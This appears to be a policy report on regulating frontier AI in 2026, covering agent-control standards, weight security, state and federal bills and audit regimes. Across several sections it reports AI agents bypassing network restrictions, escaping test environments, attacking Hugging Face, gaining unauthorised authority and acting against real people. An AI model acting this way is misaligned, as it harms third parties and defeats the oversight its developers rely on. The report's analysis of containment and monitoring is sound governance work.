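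In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the October practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Although the practices include coordination with affected parties, they carry no penalty for developers who ignore them.

The October practices also leave a gap for customers because they cover only "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. National Law Review explains that an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because an attacker directed it. The distinction helps researchers determine whether the agent itself departed from its instructions. But a legal baseline should cover both cases, since the hospitals in the example would suffer the same harm either way.

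The Stop Rogue AI Act would give NIST a year from enactment to publish standards for deploying agents. Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House in early September. The standards would cover finding agents, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them live and revoking their access. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* adds tamper-proof logs to that list. Neither summary of the bill mentions approved lists for network access or short-lived credentials, though NIST could presumably include them.

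The standards would remain voluntary for most organisations, but federal agencies and contractors would have to apply them when they buy and deploy agents. This requirement could still affect a large part of the market, because a supplier that builds the controls for government work may well sell them to all its customers. However, Axios notes that other AI bills have made little progress in this Congress.

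Some of the bill's supporters would profit from it. Palo Alto Networks sells network security. GoDaddy sells domain names and has proposed a naming service for agents based on them. Infoblox, whose business is the domain name system, praised the bill for promoting standards built on that system. Their technical arguments may be sound, but NIST should specify what an inventory must achieve and let companies choose how to build it.

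### What developers changed after the summer

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models close to release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed a network restriction. OpenAI ended that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools until it had more safeguards.

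OpenAI has also proposed that developers write a safety case before frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers would have to show in advance that their controls work, instead of relying on monitoring to detect failures. The US agencies similarly advise that leaders should approve a run only after a risk assessment. The value of either document depends heavily on who reviews it. A company's leaders have commercial reasons to approve a run, so the safety case would be much stronger if an outside reviewer could reject it.

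Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations in July. On 31 August it announced that it had halted those run by outside partners and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. This was a sensible response to a failure in a partner's set-up, but the halt on outside evaluations should not be permanent, because outside testing is one of the few checks on what developers claim about their models.

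The chipmaker NVIDIA has introduced a platform for safeguards that sit outside the model. Such products could help small companies, such as the hospital supplier, that can't build a gateway and monitoring system themselves. An auditor would still have to test each installation, since a badly configured safeguard may protect nothing.

### Will a checklist age too quickly?

Agents are improving faster than governments write standards. A fixed list of measures could be out of date before it takes effect, and a company might pass its audit while its agents exploited something the list left out. The US agencies tell developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Checklists can also divert staff from real problems to paperwork.

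The incidents of 2026 weaken much of this objection, because the missing precautions were mostly basic, such as isolation and live monitoring. Ordinary companies seem no better prepared. Mondaq cites a report by Gravitee, a software vendor, in which only 14.4% of organisations said their agents go live with full security approval.

OpenAI's case supports the reply less clearly, because the company would have scored fairly well on a checklist that covered only whether controls existed. It needed better testing of those controls more than it needed a longer checklist.

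The rule should therefore state results that an auditor can test. A requirement such as "No agent can reach an unlisted address" would stay valid as agents improve, because the auditor could test it with stronger agents each year. NIST could put the technical methods in an annex and revise them without new legislation. The number of planted violations and the time allowed for a shutdown are better suited to the annex than to the law.

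The rule could be stricter for agents with more authority. Gleb Tsipursky, who helps organisations adopt AI, argues on Common Dreams that regulators should judge agents by what they can do, such as run code or spend money, rather than by their benchmark scores. An agent that summarises memos would need few controls, while one that can change cloud systems would need all of them. He points out that authority is easier to observe than intelligence, and a definition based on permissions would also stay useful longer than one based on scores.

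The main weakness of this approach is that an agent may gain authority that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did. More capable agents could gain more, so developers testing their most capable models should apply the full baseline regardless of the agents' recorded permissions. For most customers' agents, actual permissions are a workable guide, provided the auditor checks what the agent can access instead of relying on the register.

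## What the law requires of frontier developers, and what bills would add

No law in force in the EU or the United States requires a frontier developer to reach a particular level on RAND's scale, or to prove that its agents can't leave a test environment. The binding rules take two forms. The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" protection, and a regulator can find that a company fell short. California's law, and New York's from January, require a large developer to publish its own security plan and follow it. A company in California can therefore comply fully even if its plan is weak.

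### The EU's duty to protect models adequately

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate others. Article 55 requires providers of these models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure.

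Article 55 doesn't specify which attackers this protection should stop. The security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, partly does. A company that signs the Code sets a "security goal" that specifies the attackers its defences should withstand. They must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do.

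The two named groups are close to those that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. A March 2025 draft of the Code set SL3 or an equivalent as the minimum, but the final version dropped the reference to RAND and leaves each company to decide whether it expects an attack by a state. The developer of a model that could automate AI research would find it hard to claim that it expects no such attack.

The Code lists measures for reaching the goal, although a company may use others that are equally effective. The listed measures include encryption, background checks, outside security reviews, sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out, and a register of every device and location that holds the weights. A US minimum standard could start with the same register.

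A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than some model that anyone can download. This sensibly answers the objection that guarding weights achieves little once an equally good model is public. But someone must compare the two models fairly, and the developer has an interest in the result.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign still have the duty in Article 55 and must show another way of meeting it. The Commission doesn't approve models in advance, but it can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one already on the market.

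The Act may not cover every model worth protecting, because it excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The Code covers a model's whole lifecycle, but a company could argue that neither applies to a research model it never intends to sell, such as the models that attacked Hugging Face.

### State laws that require a plan

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights against insiders and outsiders, and must cover the risks of using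 models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. After amendments that the governor negotiated, it closely follows California's text. The legislature's original version would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law has no such ban.

| Law | Who is covered | Security duty | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
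|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and of others the Commission designates | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a plan that covers the security of unreleased weights | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
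| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the other two as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois goes further by requiring yearly independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. But the audits compare a company with its own plan, so they can't make the plan any stronger. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

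A duty to follow a published plan constrains companies to some extent. A company that promised two-person approval for copying weights would break California's law if it stopped requiring that approval without publishing a revised plan and its reasons for the change. But because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, the law also gives companies a reason to write phrases such as "as appropriate", which Stelling and colleagues found throughout the frameworks that companies had published voluntarily.

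The states could fix much of this without choosing a security level. They could require developers to name in each plan the attackers it should stop, as the EU's Code does, and to list the controls a tester can check. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. That seems right, since New York and several federal drafts have borrowed the law's wording.

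### What the thresholds catch and miss

These thresholds count operations, the additions and multiplications that chips perform during training. If 100,000 chips each do 400 trillion useful operations a second, they reach 10²⁶ in about 29 days and the EU's 10²⁵ in about three. A regulator can estimate the total before training ends, which is the main advantage of these thresholds over a test of what the model can do.

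A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated quickly as algorithms improve. If better algorithms triple effective computing power each year, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate, a developer two years from now could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using a ninth as many, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵. The new model would fall below California's threshold even though it was as capable as those the law was written to cover. California has told its technology department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, but the legislature would still have to adopt them.

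The revenue test protects small companies but misses well-funded laboratories that sell nothing, which might hold some of the most valuable model weights in the world. Anthropic has proposed a better test, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes. The test would cover developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research.

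### Britain and China

The UK has no statute that sets security duties for frontier models. AISI tests models by agreement with their developers, and the government's current plans mainly cover operators of essential services.

China has binding rules for generative AI, but they regulate services offered to the public rather than the models themselves. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a service able to influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Much of that assessment covers content and data. The rules don't apply to models that a company uses only internally, including the unreleased models that a thief would most want. China's general laws on network and data security still apply to the company's computers.

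### The federal position: voluntary review

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government early access to their models but rules out compulsory licences, permits and preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers can legally decline. Officials who get access can test a model's capabilities, but the order gives them no power to make the developer protect it better.

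Compliance may be less voluntary in practice than on paper. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that a bill requiring federal approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also report that the White House's SI Force, which oversees its policy on "super intelligence", has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may feel unable to refuse such requests. Under this informal system, companies have no published criteria to meet and no clear route of appeal, which even opponents of regulation should dislike.

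Other federal law focuses more on punishing theft than on requiring companies to prevent it. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal trade secrets for a foreign government. Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, which gives developers some reason to protect model weights but sets no minimum security standard.

Export controls come closer to regulating model weights directly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department can also require a single company to obtain a licence by sending it a letter, without issuing a general rule.

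An export licence controls where a company may lawfully send its weights, such as to a data centre abroad, but it does not stop a spy from copying them. Officials could protect weights indirectly by attaching security conditions to licences, though this would cover only developers that want to move their weights overseas.

### Five proposals for mandatory rules

Several members of Congress want to replace this system with legal duties. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of their SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff has proposed the MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act, which she first introduced in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Hashim and colleagues report that under all three bills, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations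 of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would assign the review to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. Anthropic has circulated a fifth proposal among lawmakers, and Politico published the draft in October.

| Proposal | Who or what is covered | Main duties | Power to block release |
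|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models, including those a developer uses only internally | Tests by government evaluators inside the company; federal safety standards | Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models before release | Checks by independent organisations | Regulator must approve each release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Frontier developers | Independent checks and disclosure; no binding federal safety standards | Government can block dangerous models |
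| American AI Security Act | Models that Commerce would define, before first release and after major changes | NSA review of up to 60 days | Release generally depends on carrying out NSA recommendations |
| Anthropic's draft | The largest developers | The company's own published safety plan, tests and outside evaluation | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |

Senator Mark Warner has proposed a separate, similarly named bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would have NIST lead a process to test and verify models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

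Most of these proposals focus more on testing models than on guarding them. Officials can use a test to estimate how much damage a stolen copy might do, but not how easily someone could steal it. A review before release can even increase the risk of theft. Under Gottheimer's bill, a finished and perhaps dangerous model could sit on the developer's servers for an extra 60 days, and anyone who stole it during that time would have it before the public did. A bill that delays release should also require strong protection during the delay.

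Of the five, the SAFE draft is the most natural fit for such a requirement, because the government would set safety standards that models must meet. A regulator could presumably include a standard for how securely model weights are kept. The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, limit how fast a company's models improve or how much computing the company puts into them, and require a set amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

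The FRONTIER Act would have thefts reported to the government but would not set a standard for preventing them. The July text, Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists unauthorised access, modification and exfiltration (copying data out) among its "critical safety incidents". It also counts a model that evades its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, so a developer's plan would have to address containment. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte described duties that grew with a developer's size. Trahan's revision would add disclosure and audits for models that help build their successors, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

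Whether a bill covers internal use matters more for containment than any other choice about coverage. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because the models were still being tested. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, has this gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties but excludes incidents during structured testing.

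Mandatory testing also creates risk, because more tests mean more runs with safeguards switched off. In July, agents run by AISI, a government tester, took action against real people. Evaluators also need access to models, which gives thieves more people to target. Government testers and private evaluators should therefore have the same containment and security duties as developers.

### Who tests, and who goes to court

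The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent verification organisations. Gottheimer argues that outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review. His argument is strongest for cyber and weapons tests, which may draw on classified information.

Government testers also have limited capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which assesses OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, warns that a check by CAISI can constrain developers only as far as the centre's staff and tools allow. OpenAI's plan assumes a new industry of private assessors, but the institute notes that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent.

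Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review by another 30. If the government didn't finish on time, the developer could release the model. This would protect companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency would let models through by default, including those that most needed a longer review. A better rule would let the reviewer ask a court for more time when early results look dangerous.

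Anthropic's draft sets a higher bar for blocking a model. The government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or severely injured. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that no other agency could stop a model on its own.

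*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models. A developer would have to go to federal court to challenge a block. The bill would also require companies to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. By mid-September the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed over who should run the tests.

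Requiring the government to persuade a judge before it blocks a release guards against political or careless decisions, and judges can act quickly in an emergency. But evidence about a new model may be uncertain, and wrongly delaying a product is usually easier to correct than wrongly releasing one. A release of open weights can't be reversed at all. For those releases, it looks better to let the government block first and have a court review the order by a short deadline, so that an unjustified order doesn't last.

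In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The draft would bar other agencies from acting, which supports this criticism. Baker Botts correctly notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far caused damage near the draft's thresholds, but the draft's test is whether danger is foreseeable, so a lack of past disasters would not decide a case.

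Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an outline published on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises his proposals. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and the government could block models that failed independent tests. He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company used a powerful new model to develop its successor. The outline therefore covers internal use, where a model that automates research would do most of its work. Anthropic has not turned the outline into a replacement bill.

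### The arguments over a mandate

AP reports that the White House defends "self-policing" largely on the grounds of global competition, though Trump also sees AI as driving the stock market. In June the White House was sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The competition argument has some force against long reviews, since American companies would have to wait while foreign rivals carried on.

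The competition objection is much weaker against requirements to secure model weights. A foreign state that steals an American model benefits from the training without paying for it, so a rule that prevents the theft protects the American lead. Someone who cares mainly about competition has good reason to support that part of a mandate and oppose the rest.

Jacobs replies that "no industry gets to police itself", and points out that companies write their own rules while their models escape from tests and break into other companies' systems. Senator Elizabeth Warren makes a similar argument from the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, but that case is weak evidence about AI developers because it concerns chips that may have reached China. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence, because several developers lacked basic precautions that nobody had required them to take.

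OpenAI has called for mandatory rules that cover hosts and deployers as well as developers. Hosts are companies that run models on their own computers for others, and deployers put models to use in products or services. Including hosts makes sense for security because a developer may guard its own data centres well and then place the same weights on a cloud company's servers, where a thief could steal them instead. A developer may also prefer a broad rule because it shares the cost and responsibility with other companies, so lawmakers should fit each duty to what the company controls. For example, a duty to protect weights suits a company that hosts a closed model but not a customer who only sends it questions, because the customer has no copy of the weights.

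The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues for established security practice. The incidents of 2026 mostly fit that view, since the missing precautions were ordinary. A rule based on them would be easier to write and audit than a new system of AI licences. Established practice helps less with problems specific to AI models, such as hiding weights in ordinary answers or a model treating a real company as part of a simulation. These problems require additions to established practice, much as the SL5 draft adds to NIST's existing catalogue.

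Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without authorisation. Current models can already enter secured systems this way in some cases, so the bill could ban products already on sale, depending on how it combines its criteria.

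### Small firms and state laws

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, wants one consistent national standard, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He warns that differing state rules cost small companies most and may drive some services out of a state. His concern is reasonable for AI rules in general, but few small firms spend enough on training or earn enough to fall under the frontier laws. The concern would matter more if Congress adopted OpenAI's idea of covering hosts and deployers, many of which are small.

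NetChoice, a technology industry group, raised another objection in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, saying that audits and data-sharing could put trade secrets at risk. This is a real security problem because an evaluator's files could reveal a developer's methods or weak points. The law can reduce the risk by requiring evaluators to work on the developer's premises and take away as little information as possible.

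The dispute over state laws is about preemption, the power of a federal law to override them. A federal floor would override only weaker state rules, while a ceiling would also stop states from demanding more. The House draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules for three years. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful overall because of that override. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

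Opinion in Congress has moved towards treating federal rules as a minimum. The SAFE draft, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would all leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Anthropic's draft would still override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

The case for one national rule on securing model weights is fairly strong. A developer's network crosses state lines, and no state can offer official vetting or advice based on intelligence about foreign spies. Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. But barring states from going further makes sense only if the federal rule is demanding. If Congress overrode the states and required no more than a published plan, developers would be no better protected against theft, and states could no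 longer require more.

### When any of this could become law

Every bill in the current Congress lapses on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 more senators and up to 31 more representatives. A mandate therefore probably requires either Trump's consent or many Republican votes to override his veto.

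Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not begin until July 2028, and OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by that year. Regulators need time to hire staff and write standards, but simpler duties need much less. Congress could require an inventory of model weights and tested isolation for agents within a few months, and introduce the harder standards later.

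## Checking compliance and penalising failure

A duty to guard model weights means little if the regulator has only the developer's word that it complies. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), working for RAND, looked for better checks in industries that already have security rules. They compared US regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care, card payments and defence contracting (they count seven regimes but list eight). They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025.

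Relatively few of those people worked at an AI developer at the time, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk during a change of administration. A bigger limitation is that there is little public data on how secure the regulated companies are. The team could see where companies failed to follow the rules but couldn't tell which regime made them most secure.

### What a working regime needs

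Mitch and colleagues identified four elements of a regime and found more security gaps where one of them was weak. The regulator needs legal power, staff and expertise. For years an industry body ran voluntary rules for the US electric grid, and some companies didn't fully follow them. In 2005 Congress gave the body power to penalise companies that broke the rules.

A regime also needs clear requirements. Prescriptive rules require a specific control, such as a type of encryption, and are easy to check. Outcome-based rules require a result, such as keeping thieves away from a dangerous chemical, and let the company choose the method. This suits companies that differ widely, but inspectors must judge whether each company's measures are good enough. For AI, the team suggests prescriptive rules for the basics and outcome-based rules for defence against hostile states.

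An independent party then has to verify compliance. The US Defense Department at first let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found failures as basic as missing multifactor authentication, a measure that RAND's scale puts at SL1. The department now requires outside assessments of many contractors.

Enforcement can mean fines, the loss of a licence or contract, or bad publicity. Regulators in these industries usually give a company time to fix the problem and save these penalties for serious, repeated or wilful failures.

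### Nuclear plants, chemical sites and hospitals

Nuclear power has the strictest checks of these three industries. Nobody can run a reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can suspend or revoke it. Operators report performance figures and any event that could compromise security, and the NRC focuses its inspections on plants with repeated or serious problems. It also stages a mock attack on each plant at least once every three years, in which a trained force plays the kind of attackers the plant must be able to repel.

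A rule that specifies which attackers a developer must withstand could work in much the same way. Testing once every three years would not be enough, though, because a developer's systems change much faster than a reactor's, and an intruder can stay hidden on a network for months.

The chemical regime was poorly maintained. Sites holding more than a set amount of certain chemicals had to assess their weaknesses and write a security plan that met 18 outcome-based standards. Officials reviewed each plan and worked on it with the site, which could propose alternatives to measures that didn't suit it. They also screened people against a terrorist watchlist and found at least ten with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access to chemical sites.

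A 2020 review found that the US government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical facilities in more than a decade. In 2023 the programme's legal authority expired, and CISA could no longer enforce its standards. A frontier AI law should therefore set dates for revising its standards. If the law itself has an expiry date, it could lapse when models become dangerous enough to need it.

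Health care had the weakest checks. HIPAA, a privacy and security law, covers more than a million providers, insurers and related organisations, so officials can inspect very few. In the early years, officials relied mainly on organisations' own assessments. They audited 207 organisations in 2016 and 2017 and found widespread failures, including missing safeguards for electronic records.

The number of HIPAA investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, dropping to 60 at one point, while complaints and breaches rose. In 2024 the health department's inspector general judged that HIPAA audits were too narrow to assess how well organisations protected electronic records, as they had tested only 8 of the law's 180 requirements.

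Fines have been small compared with the harm. In 2018 the insurer Anthem paid $16 million, a record at the time, after hackers stole the data of almost 79 million people. That is about 20 cents per person. The health department also lists every breach that affects more than 500 people on a public website known as the "wall of shame", which may worry some organisations more than a fine.

A regulator of frontier AI would oversee a handful of large developers, so unlike HIPAA's investigators, it could inspect all of them every year instead of relying on samples.

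### Four models for AI

Mitch and colleagues use these lessons to compare four ways of improving security at AI developers:

| Model | Who has to comply | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want federal agencies as customers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
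| Industry certification | Developers that join a consortium | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the team's judgements rather than measurements, but the main trade-off seems right. Only government enforcement would bind a developer that doesn't want to take part, and that developer may well be the one that most needs checking.

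Authorisation for federal use would be quicker to set up, because the government could add it to its purchasing rules without a new law. It would also extend security controls to the networks where developers build their models. Agencies already use frontier models through approved cloud services, but that approval doesn't require the same controls on those networks. For models that handle secret data, however, the team suggests the equivalent of SL5, which RAND thought impossible in 2024, and no developer could qualify until it became possible. The existing approval programme for cloud services has also been slow enough that some agencies used unapproved services instead.

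Industry certification would make good use of developers' expertise, since they know which controls stop attacks at a reasonable cost. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes an early step towards it. The company helped found the Appia Foundation, which is to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check. But developers have a weak incentive to seek certification. A shop must accept the card industry's rules to take card payments, whereas a developer can sell a model without a certificate. Large customers or insurers could change this by requiring one.

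Under self-regulation, each company would choose its own practices, and the government would offer help such as threat intelligence, test attacks and staff vetting. That help would be useful under any of the other models too.

### From registration to suspension

Under the government-enforced approach, Congress would turn CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, into a regulator. Developers would first register each model on a secure website, giving its type, the estimated number of training operations and the source of the computing power. Because developers would supply these details themselves, the regulator should compare them with records from cloud companies and chip suppliers.

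The regulator would then use the number of operations to assign the developer to a tier. Mitch and colleagues offer these thresholds as an illustration:

| Tier | Training operations | What the developer must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 10²⁶ | Meet basic prescriptive rules, and show that it can stop attackers working for states | Regulator, through regular audits, test attacks and continuous reporting |
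| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | Meet the basic rules | Auditors, once a year |
| 3 | Below 10²³ | Register and meet the basic rules | The developer itself |

The lower tiers would cover far too many people. A hundred AI chips can reach 10²³ FLOP in about a month, and Tier 3 has no lower limit. Taken literally, the proposal would require a student to register a class project and secure it to roughly SL3, the level the report suggests for the basic rules. This is probably an oversight, since the report describes the regime as one for high-risk models, but a real law should leave out Tier 3 and start Tier 2 much higher.

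A developer in the top two tiers would next look for weaknesses in its systems, buildings, staff practices and suppliers. It would then write a security plan explaining how it will meet each requirement, and the regulator would have to approve the plan. California's law does not require this approval.

Inspectors would then compare the plan with the company's practice. They would examine access controls on site, interview security staff, developers and executives, and go through routine processes such as incident response. Between visits, the company would submit network scans and quarterly figures, including how quickly it detects and responds to attacks. Employees could report violations confidentially, and a report could trigger an inspection.

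Some developers would also face penetration testing, in which a team tries to break into the network with the owner's permission. Teams from the NSA or CISA can use classified intelligence to imitate attacks by particular states. They can take longer than commercial testers, whose tests typically last two or three months. One CISA team spent eight months on one federal agency. Their tests are probably the best evidence a regulator could get of whether a developer meets SL4.

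A developer that failed a compliance check would receive a corrective action plan with deadlines, such as 30 days for critical failures and 90 for moderate ones, and would report its progress monthly. A thief with a fast connection could copy a large model in minutes, long before a 30-day deadline, so the regulator should also be able to order temporary protection on the same day, such as taking the weights offline.

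If the developer missed its deadlines, it would face fines. In the team's example, gaps in documentation would cost $100,000 to $500,000. Repeated failure to apply core controls would cost up to $10 million. Systemic failure or wilful negligence would start at $10 million and add perhaps $5 million a day. A cap of, say, 2% of yearly revenue would limit the total, with very different effects on different companies:

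| Yearly revenue | Maximum fine | Time for the most serious fine to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | No fine possible |
| $500 million | $10 million | At once |
| $5 billion | $100 million | 18 days |
| $50 billion | $1 billion | 198 days |

A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could ignore fines capped at a share of revenue. Setting the cap at a share of revenue or of research spending, whichever is larger, would fix this.

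The last step is suspension, in which the regulator halts training or deployment until the developer fixes the problem. This would affect a company with no revenue as much as one with billions. It also looks less drastic than it did in 2025, since OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work for weeks in 2026. But halting training does not protect weights that already exist. If weight security failed, the order should also specify where the company must keep the weights in the meantime.

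### The checks now arriving

None of the checks due to begin soon in the US covers this whole sequence. Illinois' yearly audits, due from 2028, will assess only whether a company follows its own plan.

The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September starts earlier. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it sets out four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

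CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to dates at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January, and the companies "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

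The auditors are to start a month before the minimum standards exist, which is awkward. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also sets no common testing method and no government-appointed auditor. One company's audit could therefore be far more demanding than another's, and outsiders would have trouble telling which audits were stricter. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could reduce the problem over time.

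The accord also covers only half of the first proposal. Its controls address what models can do and whether they break into other people's systems. Infosecurity Magazine's summary of its four layers mentions no requirement for companies to protect model weights from theft, so an auditor could approve every control listed there while researchers kept copies of the model on their laptops.

The accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline, though it leaves room for turning its measures into law later. Congress will have working examples to copy if the companies meet the deadlines, and supporters of a mandate will have better evidence for one if the companies miss them.

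Anthropic and OpenAI went somewhat further in September by promising to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. An embedded evaluator can see the company on ordinary days as well as on days it has prepared for. By comparison, METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant and has traditionally moved them on after at most seven years, so that they don't become too close to the staff. They work for the regulator, and the plant's owner can't dismiss them. An AI company's evaluators would need similar protection, and the right to choose what they examine and to report serious problems to the government without the company's approval.

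Some in Congress want to require continuous independent evaluation. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee. That is a good reason to set up the auditing system before the next generation of models arrives.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. RAND's model for federal authorisation would also let the developer choose its assessor, but only from an accredited list. An auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient, and a company that dislikes a strict auditor can look for another.

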